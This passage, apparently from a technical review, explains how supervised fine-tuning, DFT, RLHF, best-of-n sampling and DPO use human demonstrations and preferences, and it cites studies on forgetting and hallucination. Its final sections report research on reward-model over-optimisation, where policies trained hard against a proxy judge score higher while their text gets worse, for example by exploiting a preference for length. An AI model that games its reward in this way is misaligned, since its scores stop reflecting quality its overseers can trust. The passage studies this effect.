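The identity is correct, but that conclusion doesn't follow from it. If the demonstration has a probability of one in a thousand, its weight is 1,000, but the model would sample it only once in a thousand tries. The two factors cancel, so the average is the ordinary SFT gradient. The size of the gradient is easier to see for a single token. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the target token has probability $p$, the SFT gradient on its logit is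 $1-p$, which never exceeds 1.

SFT does still push much harder on unlikely tokens than on likely ones. The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), removes this preference by multiplying each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})$$

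The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the multiplier as a fixed number. The push on the target's logit becomes $p(1-p)$:

| Probability of the target token | Push in SFT | Push in DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

DFT mostly reinforces tokens to which the model already gave a fairly high probability. A token with a probability of 1 per cent has almost no effect on training, whether it is a careless mistake or the best word in the paragraph.

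This worked very well in mathematics. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked problems and averaged each model's accuracy over five tests. SFT raised the average for Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, a small model its developers had already specialised in mathematics, from 15.9 to 18.0 per cent, while DFT raised it to 31.6. SFT improved this model's score on an easier test from 31.7 to 43.8 per cent but lowered its score on olympiad problems from 15.9 to 12.6, whereas DFT raised the olympiad score to 27.1. Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve only about 1 per cent of the olympiad problems beforehand, improved with both methods. One would expect this pattern if imitation helps weak models and can hurt strong ones.

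SFT also hurt a strong programming model. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's score on HumanEval, a standard coding test, fell from 62.2 to 54.9 per cent after training on 10,000 highly rated responses from a general collection. Training it with DFT instead raised its score to 67.7. But AI models had written those responses too, so the loss shows a weakness of SFT on outside text in general.

DFT fails when the model has something new to learn. On factual questions from real search users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1. Wu and colleagues explain that weighting by the model's confidence reinforces its existing predictions. They also found that the tokens DFT pushed down to very low probability were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. A maths solution loses little if the model doesn't learn how its author joins sentences, but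 fiction could lose a great deal, since sentence rhythm is part of what readers value.

DFT distrusts every surprising token equally, whoever wrote it. Ghiasvand and colleagues' REALM, the method that estimates each annotator's reliability, makes the distrust depend on the person. For a question with $K$ possible labels, it gives annotator $i$ a reliability $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1 and assumes that

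$$P(\tilde y\mid x,i)=\beta_i\,P_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)+\frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

where $\tilde y$ is the label the annotator chose. In other words, the annotator agrees with the model's prediction some of the time and otherwise guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Differentiating the logarithm shows that each label keeps a fraction

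$$\frac{\beta_i\,P_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)}{\beta_i\,P_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)+(1-\beta_i)/K}$$

of its ordinary pull. Suppose there are four options and the model gives the annotator's label a probability of 10 per cent. The label keeps 78 per cent of its pull if the annotator's reliability is 0.9, and 4 per cent if it is 0.1. A reliable annotator can therefore still correct the model.

Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested the more common practice of taking a majority vote among the labels before training. Voting gave 66.6 per cent accuracy on comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity, compared with 70.8 for training on all the raw labels and 73.1 for REALM. REALM also works when each example has only one label, which makes voting impossible. But it needs a fixed list of options, because "guessing at random" has no useful meaning for an essay. Developers who collect free-form writing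 need another way to find out which writers to trust, such as grading a sample from each.

### Forgetting other abilities

Fine-tuning on one task can erase skills that the examples never touch. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they have known about it in neural networks since the 1980s. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured how much of it SFT and reinforcement learning cause. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on one of three tasks and tested them on the other two, as well as on competition maths and two safety tests. For SFT, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the rest of its group. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, were:

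| Task used for training | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | RL: gain on the task | RL: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means a slight improvement. SFT also hurt the model's ability to chat. Before training, a judge preferred its replies to GPT-4's 41.6 per cent of the time. That rate fell to zero after SFT on arithmetic puzzles, but was 42.0 per cent after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles. The drop to zero suggests that the model had begun to treat every request as a puzzle, which would be as much a result of narrow data as of imitation. But reinforcement learning used equally narrow prompts and did not lower the rate.

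High learning rates can't be the whole explanation either. The 8-billion-parameter model trained at a rate of 0.000005, half the peak rate that OLMo 2's developers used for SFT. For the smaller models, Chen and colleagues used a rate twenty times higher. When they cut this rate to a tenth, the models forgot less but also learned less. Training for ten epochs (passes through the data) instead of two did not close the gap.

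Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, addressed the same objection by training dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and schedules, then comparing the best trade-offs each method achieved between new skills and old abilities. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions and software tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. As the new skill improved, the old abilities stayed almost level with reinforcement learning but declined with SFT. The decline was steepest when the new skill was maths, where even small gains came with large losses in old abilities. Models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off on the science questions. DeepSeek R1 had written the maths solutions and GPT-4o the science answers, so again the damage occurred without human demonstrations.

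Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measure that would predict forgetting under any training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task. How much the model's weights changed was a much weaker predictor. Their explanation, which they named "RL's Razor", is that among all the ways of solving a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model.

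They demonstrated this with a small image classifier that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. Its new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. As an invented example, suppose the classifier sees a 4 and gives a probability of 40 per cent to "4", 15 per cent to "8", 5 per cent to "0" and 40 per cent to the odd digits together. The smallest change that makes it always correct is to drop the odd digits and scale up the rest, so that "4" gets 67 per cent, "8" gets 25 and "0" gets 8. The divergence between the new distribution and the old one, taken in that order, is $-\ln 0.6=0.51$. Copying a teacher who labels every even image "0" would also make the classifier always correct, but the divergence would be $-\ln 0.05=3.0$.

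Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 approximates the smaller change, because it samples the model's own answers and strengthens the correct ones in proportion to how often they appear. SFT moves the model toward the teacher's labels, however far they are from its own answers. In the image experiment, the divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about clothing. When Shenfeld and colleagues computed the labels closest to the original model and used them for SFT, the classifier forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So SFT can be safe if the examples are close enough to what the model would have produced.

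Reinforcement learning seems to keep the model close to its starting point because it trains on the model's own text, known as on-policy data. It also differs from SFT by making bad answers less likely, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two features separately on the science questions. A method that only strengthened the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning, while one that made bad answers less likely but took all its text from outside did about as badly as SFT. Chen and colleagues' results also support this explanation, since removing the explicit KL penalty made little difference in most cases.

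The two teams disagree about how far the KL divergence explains forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among their language models. Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to about 27 per cent of the variation in a straight-line fit. In their data, reinforcement learning had the smallest divergences and the smallest losses, but the link was weaker among the SFT runs. For example, when a small Qwen model was trained on general knowledge using its own earlier answers, it lost 14.0 points with a divergence of 3.0. When it was trained on the 70B model's answers instead, it lost 11.9 points with a divergence of 9.2. The divergence seems to be a good warning sign of forgetting, but a developer couldn't rely on it to choose between two fine-tuning sets.

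That example also shows that training on familiar text doesn't always prevent forgetting. The small model had written the answers itself and still forgot a great deal, probably because a fixed set of answers becomes off-policy as soon as the model changes. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of every epoch and trained it on the correct ones, it matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. On-policy distillation, in which a stronger model scores the student's own text, builds on the same idea.

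The forward KL divergence that SFT minimises penalises a model for leaving out anything in the demonstrations, but these cover only the new task, so the penalty does not protect the model's old abilities. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with simple bell curves. When the model was a single curve that had to move from the old task to the new one, minimising the forward KL caused slightly less forgetting than minimising the reverse KL. When the model had one curve for old knowledge and a second that could move to the new task, minimising the reverse KL moved the second and left the first almost untouched, while minimising the forward KL took some probability away from the first. However, minimising the reverse KL also began to cause forgetting in the simulation when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

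Neither team fine-tuned language models on human writing. Human answers usually have higher perplexity than AI-written ones, so training on them should move a model further from its starting point and cause more forgetting. Mistral got worse at school maths after training on human explanations, which fits that prediction, but nobody in these studies tested it directly for essays or stories.

### Facts the model does not know

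Expert annotators bring a different risk, because they know things the model doesn't. A common worry is that a model trained to state facts it has no basis for will learn to make facts up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, using short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They asked each question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data, keeping all the training answers true.

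The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the point where its accuracy on separate test questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had picked up only a few of them, and they had done no harm. Removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 epochs the model had memorised everything, and then the unknown facts were clearly harmful. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a linear formula:

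$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the two values of $N$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown fact hurt the model's ability to use its knowledge about as much as learning a known one helped it.

The harm required both unfamiliar facts and enough training to memorise them. A model trained only on facts it had sometimes got right scored 43.6 per cent at its best and 43.2 after 50 epochs, while a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5 to 25.8. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, the second model's accuracy fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent. Developers can prevent this damage by stopping early or by filtering out the unknown facts, but filtering too strictly also lowers accuracy.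 A model trained only on facts it already knew perfectly scored 40.5 per cent, less than the model trained on facts it had sometimes got right.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models and treated the effect as a kind of forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other previously known facts peaked at 93 per cent while it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent.

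Kaplan and colleagues found two ways to avoid most of this forgetting. If the model doesn't need the new facts, developers can update only its attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. The model then learned the question format but only 1 per cent of the new facts, and it kept its old ones. If the model does need the new facts, developers can train it briefly on known facts, freeze a copy, and continue with the full data while penalising the model when its output probabilities move away from the copy's. With this penalty, accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Kaplan and colleagues also call this second method self-distillation, but it changes only the training loss and doesn't have the model restate any human answers.

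The effect is smaller in ordinary fine-tuning. When Kaplan and colleagues used 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, standard SFT lowered the model's accuracy on a set of known facts by 2.6 points. With the drift penalty, accuracy ended 3.1 points above its starting level, and a judge slightly preferred the model's replies to those produced after standard SFT.

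New facts seem to make a model forget old ones mainly when it represents the two in similar ways. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented facts about places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes for names. The realistic names caused forgetting that grew quickly with the number of facts. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for instance, the model made mistakes about real cities like Milan. The random codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. This is evidence against the popular explanation that forgetting happens because the model learns to answer every question confidently, whether or not it knows the answer. If that were the cause, both kinds of names should have done similar harm.

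A memoir or local history is full of plausible names and details that were not in any model's training data. By this account, even a true and well-written one is a riskier training example than a general essay. However, developers rarely train on such material for anything like 50 epochs, and the experiments tested short factual answers, so the size of the risk for longer prose is unknown.

### Very short answers

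Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, reports that a model fine-tuned on human answers lost its ability to write stories and jokes. The training data contained no creative writing, so this is not direct evidence that human text spoils creative writing. Jo wanted a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to give the same spread of answers as a group of people. One copy learned from opinion polls and had to produce only the letter of an option. Another learned from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers to a survey. Those answers are single words or short phrases, such as "magazines" and "newspapers" for a typical question about what people read besides books.

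Jo then asked both copies for a short story and a joke, 100 times each. The copy trained on polls wrote much as before. The *Family Feud* copy broke off about a third of its stories early and usually gave the first line of a joke without the punchline. Its training answers had all ended after a few tokens with a stop marker, so the simplest explanation is that it had learned to stop too soon. It also wrote more stories about a girl in a village than the original model did, which could mean less variety, but its jokes were more varied.

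The polls and the game show both supplied human answers, but only training on the game show answers made the stories worse. On a broad test of general knowledge, the copy trained on polls got worse and the *Family Feud* copy improved. Jo suggests that learning to match the spread of opinion across lettered options may have made the poll-trained copy worse at questions where only one lettered option was right. In both cases, the form of the training answers explains the damage better than their human origin does. Full-length human stories would not teach a model to stop after three words, so their effect on its fiction needs a separate test.

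## How training on preferences can surpass the people who give them

In preference training, people judge the model's texts instead of writing examples for it to imitate, as they do in supervised fine-tuning. Many people who couldn't write a good short story can tell a good one from a dull one, so their judgements may contain information that their own writing lacks. How much a model can improve this way depends on how reliable the judgements are and how much the model's texts vary in quality.

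### Choosing the best of several texts

The simplest way to use a judge requires no training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ responses and a judge, human or machine, keeps the one with the highest score. Take the invented model whose texts average 60 out of 100, while its annotators' texts average 55, and suppose this time that its marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect judge would pick texts averaging 78. A judge who makes mistakes gets only part of that gain:

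$$\text{average quality of the chosen text}=\mu+\rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's marks, $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, and $m_n$ is the average value of the highest of $n$ standard draws. If the judge's errors also follow a bell curve, the correlation determines how often the judge picks the better of two texts:

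| Correlation with true quality | Picks the better of two texts | Average quality, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 78 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 72 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 69 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 64 |
| 0 | 50% | 60 |
| −0.2 | 44% | 56 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.5 gets one pair in three wrong, yet the texts it chooses average 69. The formula doesn't include the judge's own writing ability, so annotators who write at 55 can raise the model's output to 69 by choosing, whereas training the model to imitate their texts would pull its output down towards 55.

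The gain is proportional to the correlation, so at zero the judge's choices are no better than random. If the correlation is negative, as it could be if annotators consistently preferred padded prose, the judge's choices make the output worse. Both effects grow with the number of candidates. With 1,000 texts instead of 16, the average rises to 76 at a correlation of 0.5 and falls to 54 at −0.2.

### Building the choice into the model

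Best-of-16 sampling has an obvious cost, since the model has to write 16 texts for each one that anybody reads. Reinforcement learning tries to make the model's first attempt as good as the chosen one. The usual objective is again the expected reward minus $\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the ideal policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$. The proof takes one step. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so a single logarithm can hold them:

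$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence can't be negative, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$ itself.

If the reward is the true mark, multiplying the invented model's bell curve by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives another bell curve of the same width, with its centre $\sigma^2/\beta$ higher. The average rises from 60 to 70 with $\beta=10$ and to 80 with $\beta=5$. The KL divergences are 0.5 and 2, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. If the reward is an imperfect judge's score, the gain at a divergence of $K$ is $\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

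The divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model is also known. It is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or 1.84 for 16 texts. With a perfect judge, the ideal policy at that divergence would gain 19 points, and best-of-16 gains 18. Choosing among samples is therefore nearly optimal when the divergence is small. Both methods work by making some of the model's possible responses more common. Whether reinforcement learning can also add abilities that the model lacked is a separate dispute.

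### OpenAI's early experiments

The founding evidence comes from OpenAI in 2020 and 2022, with models far weaker than today's. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 123,000 posts from the discussion site Reddit, each with a short summary by the post's author. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on these summaries, and their reward model learned from about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries, most of them from hired labellers. After the reinforcement learning, labellers compared the models' summaries with the ones the posts' authors had written:

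| Model | Share of comparisons won against the author's summary |
|---|---|
| Supervised only, about 13 billion parameters | 43% |
| Trained on preferences, 1.3 billion | 61% |
| Trained on preferences, 6.7 billion, adjusted for length | About 65% |

The adjustment was necessary because the preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, and it lowered their win rates by about 5 percentage points. Labellers gave the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries full marks for overall quality 45 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the authors' summaries and 20 per cent for those of a supervised model of the same size. All the models generated text at a temperature of zero, so the supervised models could also benefit from averaging out scattered errors, as the chess models did. Labellers still preferred the authors' summaries to theirs more often than not.

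These models surpassed quick notes that Reddit users had added to their posts. The labellers who supplied most of the preferences hadn't written those notes, so this evidence can't show that a model writes better than its own judges. It also doesn't show that preferences are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations. A fair comparison would have required paying the same labellers to write good summaries for the same number of hours, which Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford.

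Human reference texts can be bad. In a standard collection of news articles, labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where this preference was strong and found that 13 of the summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The summaries were probably lists of highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. A model that imitated them would learn to add facts that its source doesn't contain, even though the journalists may have made no mistakes.

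Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT. The same team of about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the models' responses. Ranking was efficient because a contractor ordered four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

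Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. The more relevant comparison is with the same model fine-tuned only on the contractors' demonstrations, which InstructGPT beat 73 per cent of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the quirks of its own trainers. But InstructGPT was trained on a large set of rankings as well as the demonstrations, so the comparison was again not at equal cost. The win rates also don't show how the models compare with the contractors' own answers.

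Preference training also had side effects. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several reading-comprehension tests and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pre-training updates into the reinforcement learning. Chen, Shenfeld and their colleagues later measured milder forgetting with reinforcement learning, but that result may not hold for every set-up.

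In both OpenAI studies, two labellers agreed on roughly 73 per cent of pairs. The bell-curve model predicts this rate if each labeller's scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with the quality they both perceived and their remaining errors were independent. By that rough estimate, human judges are good enough for large gains. However, what they both perceive as quality may partly reflect a shared bias towards long or confident answers, which no measure of agreement can detect.

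### Meta's argument against more demonstrations

Meta's developers relied on the same reasoning a year later. According to *Llama 2* (2023), they first set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and used a smaller number from their own annotators, which improved the results. They stopped after 27,540 demonstrations. When they checked 180 examples by hand, they found that the model's answers were often competitive with those written by its annotators, so they moved most of the annotation work to comparisons and eventually collected 1.4 million of them.

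The developers argue that even proficient annotators write very differently from each other, and that some of their responses are poor. A model that imitates them learns the poor responses too, and they add that its performance can't exceed the writing of the most skilled annotators. When the same people compare two responses, they arguably differ less, and the reward model soon learns to give the worst kind of response a low score. The language model may also write things that even the best annotators wouldn't have thought of, and people can still judge the results, much as they can appreciate art without being accomplished artists.

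The point about poor examples follows from the supervised loss. The claim about the most skilled annotators is less exact, because two of Zhang and colleagues' chess models, sampled at low temperatures, outplayed every player in their training data.

Meta ran no controlled test of the argument. Such a test would train two copies of one model, one on demonstrations and the other on comparisons, with the same number of annotator hours for each, and have independent readers judge the results. Meta illustrates the argument with a chart of reward-model scores for successive versions of the model, in which the lowest-scoring responses gradually disappear. Training was designed to raise scores of this kind, so a rise in them is weak evidence of better writing. Human evaluators rated the final model about level with ChatGPT, with 36 per cent wins and 31.5 per cent ties, but this doesn't show how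 much training on preferences contributed.

Whether people differ less when they compare texts also depends on how different the texts are. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched annotators' choices on 80.7 per cent of pairs when they had called one response significantly better, but on only 54.7 per cent when they had called the difference negligible. The human evaluators also agreed least with one another when the models they compared were similar in quality. A strong model tends to produce several good responses to the same prompt, so its judges face mostly pairs that are hard to rank. The correlation in the best-of-n formula may therefore be much lower for a strong model than for a weak one.

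For the first few rounds of preference training, Meta used a direct form of best-of-n. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on the one the reward model scored highest. By the third round, the model had become worse at writing rhyming poems. Each round had used only responses from the version just before it, and adding the best responses from all earlier versions largely solved the problem. A particular writing skill can evidently decline while a model is trained on a reward for general helpfulness.

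### Why a separate reward model helps

Many studies have found that two-stage methods, which train a reward model first, do better than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works without one. The experiments above don't explain why. Fitting a reward model to the comparisons can't add information to them, and neither can sampling new responses from the policy, since no person judges those. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why two-stage methods still do better in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

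They first proved that under ideal conditions the two approaches give the same result. A policy can serve as a reward model if the score of a response is the logarithm of its probability. Leave out the reference model for simplicity, and set $\beta=1$. The ideal policy for a reward $r$ then has probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$. If the best-fitting reward is $r=\log\pi$, the ideal policy is

$$e^{\log\pi(y\mid x)}=\pi(y\mid x)$$

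Reinforcement learning therefore finds the same policy as direct training. The proof assumes that both stages find the exact optimum and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions. A similar result holds with a reference model, where the direct method is DPO.

In practice the results differed. Swamy and colleagues worked with OpenAI's summarisation data and Pythia, a family of small open models. They used DPO for both offline and online training to make the comparison fair. In the offline version, the policy learned from the human comparisons. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model fitted to the same human comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when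 they used less human data. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

Swamy and colleagues then tested five explanations and found all of them incomplete:

| Proposed explanation | Evidence that it is incomplete |
|---|---|
| The model's own new texts are more informative | The reward model that labels them learned only from the old comparisons |
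| Offline training controls drift from the reference model badly | The gap remained when both versions used the same penalty |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models can learn from a wider range of data | An online round still helped when all the comparisons came from one model's texts |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar texts | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this does not explain |

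The remaining explanation is that judging is simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a maze. Checking a route only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas finding one requires knowing the right direction at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the comparisons may be enough to learn a good judge but not to learn a good writer directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that score best under some simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

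If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first shortened the task to two-word summaries, where writing is hardly more complex than judging, and the online round raised the win rate by about 1 point at most. They then kept the normal length but scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human reference summary's wording reappears in the same order. To apply this measure, a judge has to know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it could write it out. The online round brought no improvement in this test.

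The ROUGE-L test is the more convincing of the two. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve, but with ROUGE-L, further offline training still raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached a ceiling. Reward models much smaller than the policy also chose summaries about as well as larger ones did, as one would expect if judging were the simpler task. However, these results all concern summaries and small models. They explain why a separate judge can help, but because both versions learned from preferences, they don't compare learning from preferences with imitating human text.

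In the same work, Swamy and colleagues also prove a theorem about training on human text. SPIN, a method from 2024, treats each human demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own response as the rejected one. They show that for a simple variant of SPIN, the average update is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning. The update has an extra term that lowers the probability of the model's own responses, but it weights them all equally, so it averages to zero because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over a model's own responses is always zero. So, at least in this variant, preferences add nothing to imitation if the human text is always labeled the winner and nobody judges which texts are better.

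The explanation is harder to apply to long fiction. Writing a novel involves far more decisions than writing a summary, which should increase the advantage of having a judge. But telling a brilliant chapter from a competent one may take much of a novelist's skill. If so, a reward model would need many more comparisons to learn to judge fiction well than to judge summaries well.

### Where a higher score stops meaning better text

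In the best-of-n formula, more candidates always help as long as the correlation is positive, but real reward models are less dependable. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare their summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved at first and then got worse. For the policies furthest from the starting model, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Training past the point where a higher score still means better text is called over-optimisation.

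Measuring this with people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a model. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard of quality and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they fitted reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the fitted models and tracked the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

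$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and vary with the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The score starts at zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

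The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope $a-2bd$ is zero, at $d=a/2b$, with a score of $a^2/4b$. With invented constants of $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2$:

| Number of samples | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 samples gives about the same quality as choosing from four, although the fitted reward model's score would normally keep rising as the number of samples grows. Most of the achievable gain comes from the first 16 samples.

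For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a-b\log d-b$, so the peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and its height is $b\,d$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the peak is at $d=4.5$, a divergence of about 20, with a score of 1.8. The gain would disappear at a divergence of 148. In the actual experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

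Gao and colleagues attribute the loss to more than one kind of error in the reward model. One is independent random noise added to the true mark. If the correlation between score and mark is 0.5, the scores in the invented example have a standard deviation of 20, and the highest-scoring of 16 texts has an average score of 95 but an average mark of only 69. This noise makes the chosen texts' scores too high, but it can't make the texts themselves worse as the number of samples grows. They think the decline happens mainly because optimisation leads to texts unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

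Several of their results bear on how to train a strong model:

- Reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Beyond that, more data and larger reward models both raised the achievable gold score.
- A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the same reward model than a 1.2-billion one, since it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A better writer did not exploit the judge's mistakes any faster.
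- The KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given divergence the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's texts is a more promising remedy, because the reward model then learns from texts like those the policy now writes. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. In the reinforcement learning example, two rounds instead of one would raise the peak score from 1.8 to about 3.0. They did not test this prediction. Meta similarly collected new comparisons every week for Llama 2, and saw no divergence between its reward scores and those of a more general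 reward model that it used as a check.

All these curves measure the distance between a reward model and the source of its labels. If people's preferences themselves differ from good writing, that difference adds a further error, which can't be detected by comparing the reward model with a gold model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods over-optimise too, even though they don't use a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the exact form of the decline remains uncertain. Smaller models were more prone to exaggerate simple features such as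 length.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Their theory treats the responses as draws from a bell curve, as in the invented example. For $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the gain can't exceed

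$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With plenty of comparisons, the limit is the square-root law $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ that a perfect judge would reach. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. The safe distance therefore grows with the data, but only logarithmically.

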